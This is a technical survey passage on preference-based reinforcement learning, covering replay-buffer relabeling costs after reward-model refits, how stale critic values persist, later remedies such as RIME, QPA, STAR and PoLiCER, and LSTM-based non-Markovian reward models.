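For a Markovian reward model, relabeling a transition takes one forward pass through each network of the ensemble. Suppose the buffer keeps everything, as it easily can at this scale. On Walker it holds 20,000 transitions at the first session, 40,000 at the second and 200,000 at the tenth. The total is

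$$20{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 1.1 \text{ million}$$

transition evaluations, or 3.3 million forward passes with three networks. (If the first session comes straight after the 10,000 steps of exploration, the buffer sizes run from 10,000 to 190,000, and the total is 1.0 million.)

Relabeling takes little computation compared with the rest of training. With one SAC update per environment step, the critics process 20,000 batches of 1,024 transitions, or about 20 million transitions, between two feedback sessions. The last and largest relabeling covers 200,000, about 1% as many. Each transition also takes more computation in a SAC update than in relabeling, because SAC's networks have 1,024 units per layer instead of the reward networks' 256, and training them requires a backward pass as well as a forward one.

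The reward of one step also doesn't depend on the reward of any other, so a graphics processor can compute thousands at once and in any order. At 1,024 transitions per batch, the last relabeling on Walker takes 196 batches.

The cost does grow quickly with the number of sessions. For $n$ sessions, $K$ steps apart, the total is

$$K\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

evaluations per network, because each session relabels everything collected so far. On Quadruped, 20 sessions instead of 10 raise it from 1.1 million to 4.2 million. Part of this increase comes from the run being twice as long. If the length of the run stays fixed, holding sessions twice as often roughly doubles the cost.

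Frequent refits require many reward evaluations in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, which trains its agents for 100,000 steps. After 18 rounds of exploration, the agents refit the reward model and relabel the buffer every 500 steps, for a total of 182 times. With full-length episodes, this takes about 10 million evaluations, or about 100 per stored frame on average. Each evaluation also takes more computation than on Walker because the input is an image rather than 30 numbers. The paper gives the computation needed to process rewards as one reason for capping the buffer at 100,000 frames, although a run of 100,000 steps never exceeds the cap.

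### Computing rewards when the critic needs them

Instead of relabeling the whole buffer, an algorithm can leave it alone and compute rewards only for the transitions it draws. Researchers in imitation learning were already doing this before PEBBLE. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trained agents to copy an expert's demonstrations. Their reward comes from a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's. If $D(s,a)$ is the probability it assigns to a transition being the expert's, the reward is

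$$r = \log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big).$$

A transition with $D = 0.88$ has a reward of about 2, and one with $D = 0.5$ has a reward of zero. The discriminator has to adapt as the agent gets better at imitating, so this learned reward changes throughout training, just as a preference-based one does.

After each episode, Kostrikov and colleagues update the discriminator once for every step of the episode, then update the agent the same number of times. Each agent update draws a batch from the buffer and computes its rewards with the latest discriminator, so the buffer doesn't need to store rewards that could become outdated. With this off-policy design, their method needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as similar earlier imitation methods.

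For a Markovian reward model, both approaches give the critic the same rewards for the same batch. The choice between them is only a matter of cost. Let $N$ be the number of transitions in the buffer, $B$ the batch size and $U$ the number of critic updates between two refits. Each network in the ensemble then needs

- $N$ evaluations per refit to relabel everything, or $N/U$ per critic update;
- $UB$ evaluations per refit to compute rewards at sampling time, or $B$ per critic update.

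Relabeling the whole buffer therefore takes less computation as long as $N < UB$. It also needs one evaluation for each new transition as it enters the buffer, but this adds little. The table compares the two methods for Lee and colleagues' settings, assuming one update per step and one interval per session.

| Task | Comparisons | Steps between sessions | Sessions | Evaluations, relabeling everything | Evaluations, at sampling |
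|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,400 | 20,000 | 10 | 1.1 million | 205 million |
| Quadruped | 1,400 | 20,000 | 20 | 4.2 million | 410 million |
| Meta-World | 10,000 | 2,400 | 156 | 29 million | 192 million |

On Walker, computing rewards at sampling time would take nearly 200 times as many evaluations as relabeling the whole buffer, because SAC draws each transition about 100 times or more between two sessions and the reward is the same each time. More frequent refits narrow the gap, as in the Meta-World row, where the batches are also smaller, at 512. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses 500-step intervals, and relabeling everything still takes fewer evaluations there for batches larger than about 110, again at one update per step.

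Relabeling at sampling time takes fewer evaluations than relabeling the whole buffer when the reward changes often and the buffer is large. Suppose an imitation run like those of Kostrikov and colleagues has episodes of 1,000 steps and batches of 100. Then $UB$, the number of sampling-time evaluations between reward changes, is 100,000, and in a run of a million steps the buffer exceeds that size after a tenth of the run. Relabeling the whole buffer after every episode would take about 500 million evaluations, against 100 million at sampling time. If the reward model changed after every critic update, $U$ would be 1, and relabeling the whole buffer each time would be impractical.

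An implementation can also store with each reward the version number of the reward model that computed it, and recompute the reward only when SAC draws the transition and the number is out of date. Each transition is then evaluated at most once per version, and transitions that SAC doesn't draw aren't evaluated. On Walker this saves almost no evaluations, because SAC draws practically all the transitions. With 100,000 transitions, 500 updates per refit and batches of 256, it would take about 72,000 evaluations per refit, compared with 100,000 for relabeling everything and 128,000 for computing every reward at sampling time.

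For small networks like Walker's, these differences matter little in practice. Relabeling every stored transition is simple and requires no changes to the SAC code, because the critic still reads rewards from the buffer.

### Relabeling since PEBBLE

Full relabeling quickly became standard. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a core feature of PEBBLE and of three later algorithms, RUNE, SURF and MRN. *PRIMT* (2025), which gets its feedback from foundation models, builds all the methods it compares on PEBBLE and relabels the whole buffer whenever it has a new reward model. Such comparisons don't measure the effect of relabeling, because every method in them uses it.

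Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) extend relabeling to several buffers in *PB²*. They argue that a single agent keeps producing similar clips, which are hard to tell apart and add little information about what the judge wants. They therefore train three agents at once on a shared reward model. One agent maximises only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that let a classifier identify them, provided their return is at least 90% of the first agent's. Each agent has its own buffer, and the algorithm relabels all three buffers whenever it refits the reward model.

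On Walker-walk, Driss and colleagues used 100 comparisons, ten per session, with 20,000 steps between sessions. If each agent takes that many steps, relabeling over the ten sessions requires 3.3 million forward passes. PEBBLE would require the same number, because it uses one buffer and three reward networks, while their method uses three buffers and one network. When the scripted judge answered at random on pairs whose true returns differed by less than 10%, their agents reached a return of about 750, compared with about 350 for PEBBLE.

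Driss and colleagues' pseudocode stores the diversity bonus next to the learned reward but recomputes only the learned reward. The classifier behind the bonus also keeps training, so a stored bonus can go stale just as a stored reward can. They also switch the bonus off for about 5,000 steps after each refit so that the agents can first adjust to the new reward.

*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) uses GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI language model, as the judge. The agent controls the lights at a simulated four-way junction, and the language model compares written descriptions of the traffic. It is prompted to favor lower carbon emissions with little or no loss of throughput. The agent learns with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. It first collects transitions while training on an arbitrary stand-in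 reward. Relabeling makes these transitions usable for the real task, as it does for those PEBBLE collects with its exploration rewards.

Zhao and colleagues collect feedback every 5,000 steps and relabel all stored transitions after each update of their three reward networks. A run uses about 20,000 labels, with up to 1,024 per session. This implies roughly 20 sessions, and relabeling then takes about a million evaluations per network. The labels cost 10 to 20 cents per run. The language model was unsure about 44% of the pairs, and the reward model trained only on the rest.

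After about 40,000 steps, the preference-trained agent did better than agents trained only for throughput or only for low emissions. It came close to an agent trained on a weighted sum of both, emitting about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second compared with 60. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the best of nine weightings for that agent. In the first 20,000 steps, however, the preference-trained agent learned more slowly than all the agents with fixed rewards, even though its buffer never contained a stale reward. Zhao and colleagues suspect the changing reward model was the cause but didn't test this.

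## What relabeling does not repair

Right after a full relabel, every reward in the replay buffer comes from the current reward model. The critic and its target network haven't changed, so their estimates still reflect rewards from earlier reward models. The current reward model may also assign wrong rewards to old behaviour, and relabeling then puts those errors into the buffer. Most of the buffer still contains old behaviour, so most of the critic's updates use situations that the agent now rarely meets.

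Several algorithms built on PEBBLE are relevant to these problems, but most were designed to address others, such as overestimated values or wasted comparisons. Their higher scores may therefore have little to do with the changing reward.

### How long old values last in the critic

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that just after a relabel, every estimate in the target network is wrong by the same amount $E$. Suppose also that the critic fits its Bellman target at once. The reward in the target is correct, but the bootstrapped part is off by $\gamma E$, so the critic is off by $\gamma E$ too. The target network then moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic, which changes its error to

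$$(1-\tau)E + \tau\gamma E = \big[1 - \tau(1-\gamma)\big]E.$$

Each update of the target network removes only a fraction $\tau(1-\gamma)$ of the error. If SAC updates the target network once every $u$ gradient steps, the error falls to about 37% of its starting size after

$$T = \frac{u}{\tau(1-\gamma)}$$

gradient steps. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Hu, Li and colleagues, lists the settings for PEBBLE's SAC as $u = 2$, $\tau = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. That makes $T$ equal to 40,000 gradient steps.

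With one gradient step per environment step, $T$ is twice PEBBLE's 20,000-step interval between sessions on Walker, so 61% of the error remains at the next refit. For example, a refit that raises every reward by 0.1 should raise every value by 10, but the target network's values are still about 6 too low by the next session. If every refit added another 0.1, the error just after each refit would grow from 10 towards 25.

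The delay is long because the target network and the critic follow each other. The target network needs about 140 updates to close half the distance to a fixed critic. Here the critic moves only as the target network moves, so halving the error takes about 13,900 updates, or 27,700 gradient steps. Raising $\tau$ to 0.05 would cut $T$ to 4,000 steps but weaken the target network's protection against diverging values. A real critic needs many gradient steps to fit its target, so the true delay is probably longer than the model's.

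### Which errors change behaviour

The 40,000 steps may not matter much, because SAC's actor compares the actions available in each state. If every value is 10 too low, the same action still ranks highest and the actor's update is the same. Errors hurt the policy only when they differ between actions in the same state.

Many uneven errors fade much faster. Suppose that the error at the agent's next step is, on average, $\lambda$ times the error at the current step. A uniform error has $\lambda = 1$. An error that changes at random from one step to the next has $\lambda = 0$. The bootstrapped part of the target is then off by $\gamma\lambda E$, and the same derivation gives

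$$T = \frac{u}{\tau(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Steps over which the error persists | $T$ in gradient steps | Error left after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 40,000 | 61% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 20,100 | 37% |
| 0.9 | about 10 | 3,670 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 400 | practically none |

Errors that differ between gaits, such as striding and shuffling, last longer than errors that vary within a single stride, which disappear long before the next session. They last because a Walker tends to keep the same gait. These errors are nearly uniform within each gait, so $\lambda$ is close to 1.

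In the earlier example, a refit adds 0.1 per step to the reward for striding and nothing to the reward for shuffling, so the value of striding should rise by 10. In the model, the critic's estimate has risen by about 4 by the next feedback session. The estimate moves in the right direction from the first update, and if the two gaits were nearly equal in value before the refit, a rise of 4 may be enough to switch the policy to striding. If shuffling was well ahead, the policy will still shuffle, and the judge will see shuffling clips again in the next session even though the last answers already favoured striding.

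So the objection holds for the constant that a refit adds by accident, but it doesn't apply to a lasting preference for one way of moving over another, which the new comparisons were often meant to teach. Driss and colleagues switch off their diversity bonus for about 5,000 steps after each refit, which gives the agents some time to adapt. At PEBBLE's settings, 5,000 steps would remove about three quarters of an error with $\lambda = 0.9$ but only 12% of one with $\lambda = 1$.

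To measure this delay on its own, an experimenter could stop a run just after a refit and continue it twice from the same relabeled buffer and policy, once with the old critic and once with a critic already trained to convergence on the new rewards. Any difference between the two runs would come from the old values, since the reward model and the data would be identical.

### Discarding the critic, or making the reward fit it

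The reward in PEBBLE changes most sharply at the end of exploration, when the agent stops earning rewards for novelty and starts earning them from the reward model. By then the critic has learned which actions lead to unfamiliar postures. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later algorithm built on PEBBLE, states that PEBBLE resets the Q-network at this point and keeps only the policy. The pseudocode in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark whose code includes a standard implementation of PEBBLE, is consistent with this, since its exploration routine returns only the buffer and the policy. At later sessions, PEBBLE relabels the buffer and keeps the existing critic.

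A reset removes the old values completely, but in the model above a new critic's outputs start near zero. If rewards now average 0.5, the correct values are around 50, so the new critic starts about 50 too low and is still about 30 too low after 20,000 steps. Most of that error is uniform and therefore harmless, but the new critic also starts without a learned ranking of actions, which is all the actor uses. A reset makes sense if the old ranking is worse than none, which is plausible when the old values measured novelty. This is much less plausible after a refit that has only adjusted the reward for a few gaits.

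Cheng and colleagues found that even the one reset can do harm. On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, with 30% of the preference labels deliberately wrong, performance dropped sharply at the switch from exploration to preference learning. They attribute the drop to the new critic, which trains on a reward model fitted to bad labels and gives the actor a poor signal, erasing what the policy gained from exploring.

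Their remedy goes the other way: instead of discarding the critic because it doesn't match the reward, they make the reward model match the critic. During exploration they train the reward model to predict the novelty reward, scaled to fit the range of its tanh output:

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{r^{\text{int}} - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\, -1+\delta,\, 1-\delta\Big)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the novelty rewards, $\delta$ is a very small number, and "clip" replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A posture whose novelty reward is one standard deviation above the mean gets a reward of about 0.33. The policy, the critic and the reward model are then consistent with one another when the first comparisons arrive, and RIME keeps all three. With this *warm start*, performance dropped less at the switch and recovered faster.

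RIME's second component is a filter for wrong labels. It ignores labels that disagree too strongly with the reward model's prediction and reverses those that disagree extremely. Cheng and colleagues tested the components separately, with five runs each. Scores are returns on Walker and success rates in percent on Button Press, a Meta-World task.

| Method | Walker, 10% wrong labels | Walker, 30% wrong | Button Press, 10% wrong | Button Press, 30% wrong |
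|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93 | 22 |
| PEBBLE with warm start | 821 | 483 | 93 | 26 |
| RIME without warm start | 688 | 457 | 97 | 65 |
| RIME | 909 | 741 | 100 | 80 |

On its own, the warm start added 72 and 52 points on Walker, less than the spread between runs, and almost nothing on Button Press. With the filter, it added 221 and 284 points on Walker. Much of that gain may come from better filtering, because the filter uses the reward model's predictions to spot bad labels, and a model that starts with some information about the states may spot them more accurately. The curves at the switch are better evidence that the handover itself matters, but they come from runs with many wrong labels. They also compare keeping everything with both resetting the critic and starting the reward model from scratch, so they don't show the effect of keeping only the critic.

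The warm start also deals with only one change of reward. Every later refit still leaves the critic with out-of-date values.

### When the new model is wrong about old behaviour

The reward model trains on all comparisons so far, so a refit shouldn't erase early judgments about falls. But the comparisons cover little of the replay buffer. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on Walker-walk, the judge compares ten pairs of 50-step segments every 20,000 steps, which covers at most 1,000 steps, or 5% of the new experience. The rewards for the rest depend on how the reward model generalises.

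Relabeling can make an individual reward worse. Early versions of the reward model learned from comparisons that showed little except falls. A later version also has to predict preferences between strides, and the weight changes that improve those predictions can change the rewards it gives to falls that no comparison covers. The old rewards for those falls may have been better, but keeping them wouldn't help much because the replay buffer would then mix rewards from different versions of the model, which is the problem relabeling solves.

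Hu and colleagues argue that accuracy on old behaviour matters little anyway. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let $\alpha$ be the average gap, over the same states and actions, between the critic's estimates and the correct values under the learned reward. They show that the critic's average error relative to the true reward is at most

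$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.05 contributes up to $0.05/(1-\gamma) = 5$ to the total error. The critic's delay is counted in $\alpha$. Neither term includes old behaviour unless the current policy still produces it.

Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, and it has two weak points. First, the proof assumes that the agent's next state has the same distribution as its current one, which is reasonable for a Walker in a steady gait but not for one that hasn't yet settled into a gait at the start of an episode. Second, $\alpha$ depends on old behaviour. The critic trains on the whole buffer, so a wrong reward for an old posture can also change its estimates for similar postures that the agent still visits.

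QPA draws its queries only from recent trajectories, on most tasks the last ten. In one experiment, PEBBLE had to teach a point to cross a square to reach a goal, using eight comparisons in all between five-step clips. Choosing clips at random, or where the reward networks disagreed most, usually gave clips from places where the agent no longer went. On Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run (a two-legged, cheetah-like robot), the clips that PEBBLE chose were also unlikely under the current policy. Drawing queries from recent trajectories, with no other change to PEBBLE, improved performance considerably on all three.

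In another experiment they drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole buffer, and performance fell. This is fairly direct evidence that when labels are scarce, it isn't worth using comparisons to make rewards for old behaviour more accurate. The experiment doesn't measure how much a changing reward hurts performance, because every version refitted the reward model on the same schedule and relabeled everything after each refit.

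Querying only recent behaviour also has a drawback. Both clips in a pair come from the same few episodes, so judges never compare an early fall with a late stride, and the learned rewards for one can shift by a constant relative to the other. If the reward model rates the early falls too high, the policy may move back towards falling until new comparisons correct the rewards.

In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models are reliable on trajectories like those the judge has compared, but less reliable on unfamiliar ones that the agent reaches by exploring. These errors do the most damage close to the current policy, because they affect the next policy update. Their method, PPE, sends the agent into rarely sampled regions near its current behaviour. It then picks queries from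 a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, which widens the range of judged behaviour that the reward model learns from.

PPE developed from the same idea as QPA. An earlier workshop paper, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024), concentrated its queries near the policy and found that more diverse feedback made each comparison more useful. This conflicts less than it seems to with Hu and colleagues' finding that spending queries on the distant past hurts, because Zhu and colleagues want diversity around the current policy, including behaviour that isn't in the buffer yet.

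In the PPE paper's continuous-control experiments, PPE needed fewer comparisons and less experience than the baseline methods. The gain could come from better exploration, which would also help an agent with a fixed reward, or from a more accurate reward model, which would help even if it were fitted only once. Neither would repair the critic's old values. PPE may make later changes to the reward model smaller, since a model already trained on judgements of nearby behaviour should need less correction when the policy reaches that behaviour, but this is a guess.

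*SENIOR* (2025) also steers exploration, towards states that people favour but the agent has seldom visited. It estimates how densely the preference data cover a state, $\hat f_{\mathcal P}$, and how densely the agent's own experience covers it, $\hat f_{\mathcal E}$, and bases a bonus on the ratio $\hat f_{\mathcal P}/\hat f_{\mathcal E}$. If two states both have a preference density of 0.2 but have visit densities of 0.05 and 0.4, their ratios are 4 and 0.5. The method rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1, then adds them to the learned reward with a weight that shrinks exponentially during training.

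This bonus also changes over time. New comparisons alter the numerator, new visits alter the denominator, and the weight falls throughout. An implementation that stored the sum of reward and bonus in the buffer would have to recompute both when relabeling, not just the learned reward.

### Giving recent experience more weight

If the replay buffer for Walker keeps every transition, nine tenths of each SAC batch at the tenth session was collected before the ninth. Relabeling gives those transitions current rewards but doesn't make them more relevant.

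QPA changes the sampling with a method Hu and colleagues call *hybrid experience replay*. Half of each batch comes from the whole buffer and half from the recent trajectories that also supply the queries. If the recent set is ten Walker episodes, it holds 10,000 transitions. With a buffer of 200,000, SAC then draws each recent transition about 10.5 times as often as under even sampling. The critic therefore trains more on behavior like that the judge has just compared, where the reward model should be most accurate. After the last feedback session, QPA returns to even sampling.

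The Walker-walk scores, averaged over five runs with a scripted judge, are high for so few comparisons. SURF, the other preference-based method here, also builds on PEBBLE. It adds labels that the reward model predicts with high confidence.

| Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |

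But hybrid replay is only part of QPA. QPA cuts every compared pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips, all with the original label. It uses one reward network, while PEBBLE and SURF use three. The differences in performance are also less clear on other tasks. On Meta-World's Drawer Open, QPA succeeded 65% of the time and PEBBLE 58%, with a standard deviation above 40 points for both.

Adding only hybrid replay to PEBBLE is a cleaner test, since the queries, the reward model and the relabeling stay the same. It slightly improved performance on some tasks. Policy-aligned queries alone had a clear effect, and combining them with hybrid replay worked best. Within QPA, drawing no extra recent transitions lowered performance, while drawing 80% of the batch from recent trajectories did about as well as drawing 50%.

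These results suggest that an excess of old behaviour does PEBBLE little harm as long as the rewards are current. Giving recent data extra weight helps once the comparisons also cover recent behaviour, but this benefit may not depend on the reward changing. Hu and colleagues took the idea from replay methods for ordinary reinforcement learning, where sampling more recent data can help even under a fixed reward. They suggest that this general advantage explains the gain from using hybrid replay on its own. Running SAC on the true reward with and without hybrid replay would show how much of the gain is unrelated to preferences.

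Extra recent data can also shorten the delay in the critic by helping it fit its targets for current behaviour, but it doesn't make the target network move faster. The 40,000-step delay in the idealised model therefore stays the same, because that model already assumes the critic fits its targets perfectly.

### Restraining the value estimates

A critic trained on a learned reward can overestimate values for two reasons unrelated to refits. The reward model may overrate some behaviour because it has overfitted a small set of comparisons. The critic may also overrate actions that rarely occur in the buffer, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with an algorithm called SEER.

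SEER smooths the labels. Instead of training the reward model to give the preferred clip a probability of 1, it aims for $1-\varepsilon$. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the best gap between the two clips' total rewards is then

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

That comes to 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Bai and colleagues present smoothing as a way to reduce overfitting, but it should also make refits less disruptive. Without it, the scale of the rewards could keep growing, whereas smoothing gives the scale a target that stays the same from one session to the next. Even with smoothing, a refit can still add a constant to every reward.

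For the second problem, SEER trains an extra critic that bootstraps only from actions in the buffer. In tasks with a limited set of actions, it stores the buffer as a graph, with states as nodes and transitions as links, and relabels all the links after each refit. The update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\hat r_\psi(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} \hat Q(s',a')\Big],$$

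where $\hat p$ is the frequency of each outcome in the buffer and $A(s')$ is the set of actions that the agent has actually tried in $s'$. Leaving out untried actions can only lower the maximum. Bai and colleagues prove that the resulting values never exceed the optimal ones for the learned reward, and equal them once the data include every state and action. In continuous tasks such as Walker, a neural network and a softened maximum over stored actions take the graph's place. A penalty then keeps the policy close to the one that the cautious critic would recommend.

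The graph version might also shorten the critic's delay, though Bai and colleagues didn't design it for that. It updates states in reverse order, so a new reward late in an episode quickly affects the values of earlier states. If the graph has no loops, one complete backward sweep is enough. However, the main critic still learns in the usual way, and the graph affects it only through the penalty.

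The group's next paper, *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses the same two components with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm similar to SAC. On Cheetah-run, STAR's critic overestimated the value of its policy by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for MRN. MRN tunes its reward model according to how well the critic performs.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the critics learned from a learned reward, while Bai and colleagues computed the "true" values from the benchmark's own reward. A learned reward has no natural zero or scale. Suppose the true reward averages 0.5 per step and the learned one 0.6. A perfect critic's values would be 60 where the true values are 50, and the test would count that as a 20% overestimate. Comparing the critic's values with the policy's actual return under the learned reward would separate errors in the critic from errors in the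 reward model. Measuring this just before and just after each refit would also show how much error the change of reward leaves in the critic.

Removing the components one at a time gives firmer evidence that both are useful. Scores are returns on Cheetah-run and percentage success rates on the two Meta-World tasks.

| Version | Cheetah-run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 492 | 10 | 42 |
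| Label smoothing only | 580 | 41 | 51 |
| Cautious critic only | 609 | 50 | 60 |
| STAR, with both | 714 | 65 | 81 |

Several findings suggest that these gains come mainly from reducing overfitting and overestimation. STAR also did well on fixed datasets with preferences collected in advance, where no feedback sessions interrupt policy training. It scored 58.7 on maze tasks and 91.5 on locomotion tasks, while DTR, a recent method for such data, scored 55.9 and 88.7. Tasks with many comparisons needed less smoothing than tasks with few, as one would expect if smoothing mainly prevents overfitting.

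Cheng and colleagues got a different result with label smoothing. With 30% of the labels wrong, adding it to PEBBLE barely changed the Walker score, which was 425 with smoothing and 431 without. Wrong labels contradict the right ones, so the reward model can't fit them all by increasing the scale of its rewards, and there is less growth for smoothing to restrain. The two results are compatible, but they show that smoothing doesn't fix unstable rewards in every case.

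### Resetting the reward model and the critic together

The most recent of these methods, PoLiCER, again uses a reset. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) present it in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like Hu and colleagues, they object that many queries show behaviour the current policy is unlikely to produce, so PoLiCER picks clips by how likely the current policy is to produce them. But they argue that these queries alone give guidance that is too local. The model overfits to early feedback, and the value estimates become too high.

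PoLiCER therefore resets a reward estimator together with its Q-function during training, and uses the critic's outputs to decide when. It resets both because a newly initialised reward model can settle on a different zero point and scale, and a critic kept from before the reset would have to unlearn the difference at the slow rate worked out above. Resetting selectively also matters, because each reset discards a ranking of actions that may still be mostly right.

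Heo and colleagues found that PoLiCER consistently outperformed earlier preference-based methods across locomotion and manipulation tasks. Of all the remedies, it comes closest to removing old values from the critic during training, but it also removes the old reward model. Any gain from the reset could therefore come from removing the reward model's early errors, the critic's overestimates, or values the critic learned from an earlier reward. Resetting only the critic after refitting the reward model would rule out the first explanation. Doing the same reset in an agent that learns from a fixed reward would then show how much of the gain comes from reducing overestimation alone.

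## What goes stale when the reward model has memory

Relabeling a transition on its own works only if the reward depends only on that transition's state and action. Human judgements often depend on earlier events too. Someone watching a robot set down a cup will rate the same movement differently if the robot has just spilled the contents. To predict such judgements, a reward model needs a memory of the trajectory so far. Refitting the model then changes this memory as well as the rewards. If the agent also uses the memory as an input, relabeling only the rewards leaves outdated memory values in the replay buffer.

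### A treasure that pays only with the key

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a task called Key. An agent takes 100 steps around a unit square, each of length 0.1 plus a little noise. The square has a key zone near the bottom and a treasure zone near the top. Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already passed through the key zone, and 0 otherwise. The state contains only the agent's two coordinates, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key.

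A Markovian reward model can't represent this rule, because it has to give both cases the same reward. Even correct rewards wouldn't be enough for an agent that sees only its position. Suppose the agent held the key on 30% of its stored visits to some spot in the treasure zone. Its critic learns an average reward of 0.3 there, which is wrong for every visit. Stale rewards cause the same averaging in a mixed buffer, but relabeling can't fix it here because every reward is already current. The policy also can't choose the right direction from position alone, since halfway between the zones it should go down without the key and up with it. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) notes that Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if both the transitions and the rewards are Markovian.

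Early and colleagues add a hidden state $h$ that accumulates information along the trajectory. The return of a trajectory $\xi$ is then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $F$ is the rule that updates the hidden state. At each step the hidden state changes first and the reward follows from the new value. In the Key task, $h$ starts at 0, becomes 1 when the agent enters the key zone and stays there.

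The hidden state can represent something in the environment that the state leaves out, such as the key, or something in the judge's mind. The paper's examples of the latter include the mood of a household robot's owner, which depends on what has happened so far, and the peak-end rule, the tendency to rate an experience by its most intense moment and its ending.

The formulation's one restriction is that $h$ may record events but not influence them. If the key also opened a door, the same move from the same position could lead to different next states, and the problem would be harder because the dynamics would be partly hidden. Because of this restriction, the stored next state $s'$ stays valid however much the model of $h$ changes.

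### Step rewards from whole-trajectory scores

The reward model is trained only on each trajectory's return, so it has to learn from that one number when the agent picks up the key. Early and colleagues treat this as *multiple instance learning*, in which groups of items ("bags") have visible labels but the labels of the items themselves ("instances") are hidden. In the classic binary version, which Castro-Macías, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) describe in *torchmil*, a bag's label is the maximum of its instances' labels, so a medical image is positive if any patch of it is. For Early and colleagues, the bag is a trajectory, the instances are its steps, and the label is the sum of the steps' rewards. The order of the steps also matters, but the simplest multiple instance learning methods ignore it.

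Training minimises the squared difference between a trajectory's true return and the sum of the model's predicted rewards. Suppose two trajectories each spend 40 steps in the same part of the treasure zone, but only the first passed through the key zone beforehand. Their true returns are 40 and 0. The model can fit both only if it retains some information about the early steps when it predicts rewards for the later ones.

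Their models do this with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. An LSTM passes two vectors from each step to the next, as the documentation of the machine-learning library MindSpore describes. The *cell vector* $c$ is the long-term store, and the *output vector* $z$ is the part that other layers can read. Leaving out the time index on the gates, the update is

$$c_{t+1} = g^{\text{forget}} \odot c_t + g^{\text{in}} \odot \tilde c, \qquad z_{t+1} = g^{\text{out}} \odot \tanh(c_{t+1}),$$

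where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors unit by unit. The network computes the three gates, all between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous output vector $z_t$. It computes the proposed new content $\tilde c$, between −1 and 1, from the same inputs. In the terms of *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, the input gate decides when to read data into the cell, the forget gate resets it and the output gate reads it out. To remember the key, a unit could open its input gate in the key zone and afterwards keep its forget gate near 1.

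Early and colleagues compared three ways of turning an LSTM's output into rewards. The first, from *In Defense of LSTMs for Addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems* (Wang and colleagues, 2020), predicts only the return of the whole trajectory. Early and colleagues therefore calculated each reward by subtracting the predicted return up to the previous step from the predicted return up to the current step. The model was never trained to predict these partial returns, and the rewards were often poor. Their second model outputs a reward at every step and adds them up to predict the return, so the rewards themselves are trained.

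The third model adds a *concatenated skip connection*. In the second model, the layers that compute the reward receive only $z$, so $z$ must encode the agent's current position as well as its past. The skip connection passes the current step's features directly to those layers alongside $z$, so the LSTM only has to track the history. This matters because Early and colleagues gave their LSTMs only two units.

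They tested the models on five tasks, with a scripted oracle computing the return labels:

| Task | What pays | What the hidden state must track |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure zone costs 1 per step up to step 50 and pays 1 afterwards | Time |
| Moving | A treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position and direction |
| Key | The treasure zone, after a visit to the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
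| Charger | The treasure zone, in proportion to the charge collected | Charge, up to 1, at 0.02 per step in the charging zone |
| Lunar Lander | Landing for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | Steps spent on the pad |

The first four use the same square and 5,000 trajectories each. Early and colleagues selected these trajectories from random behaviour to cover a wide range of outcomes. Lunar Lander's state consists of eight numbers, and its episodes last up to 500 steps.

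On Key, the Markovian model's mean squared error on the return was 7.8, against 0.36 to 0.49 for the three LSTM models. The LSTM model that works by subtraction predicted returns best, but its error on single-step rewards was 0.010, barely below the Markovian model's 0.011. The model with the skip connection had the lowest error on single-step rewards, 0.001. A model can therefore predict returns well without predicting single-step rewards well. Averaged across the five tasks, the skip-connection model was best at predicting both.

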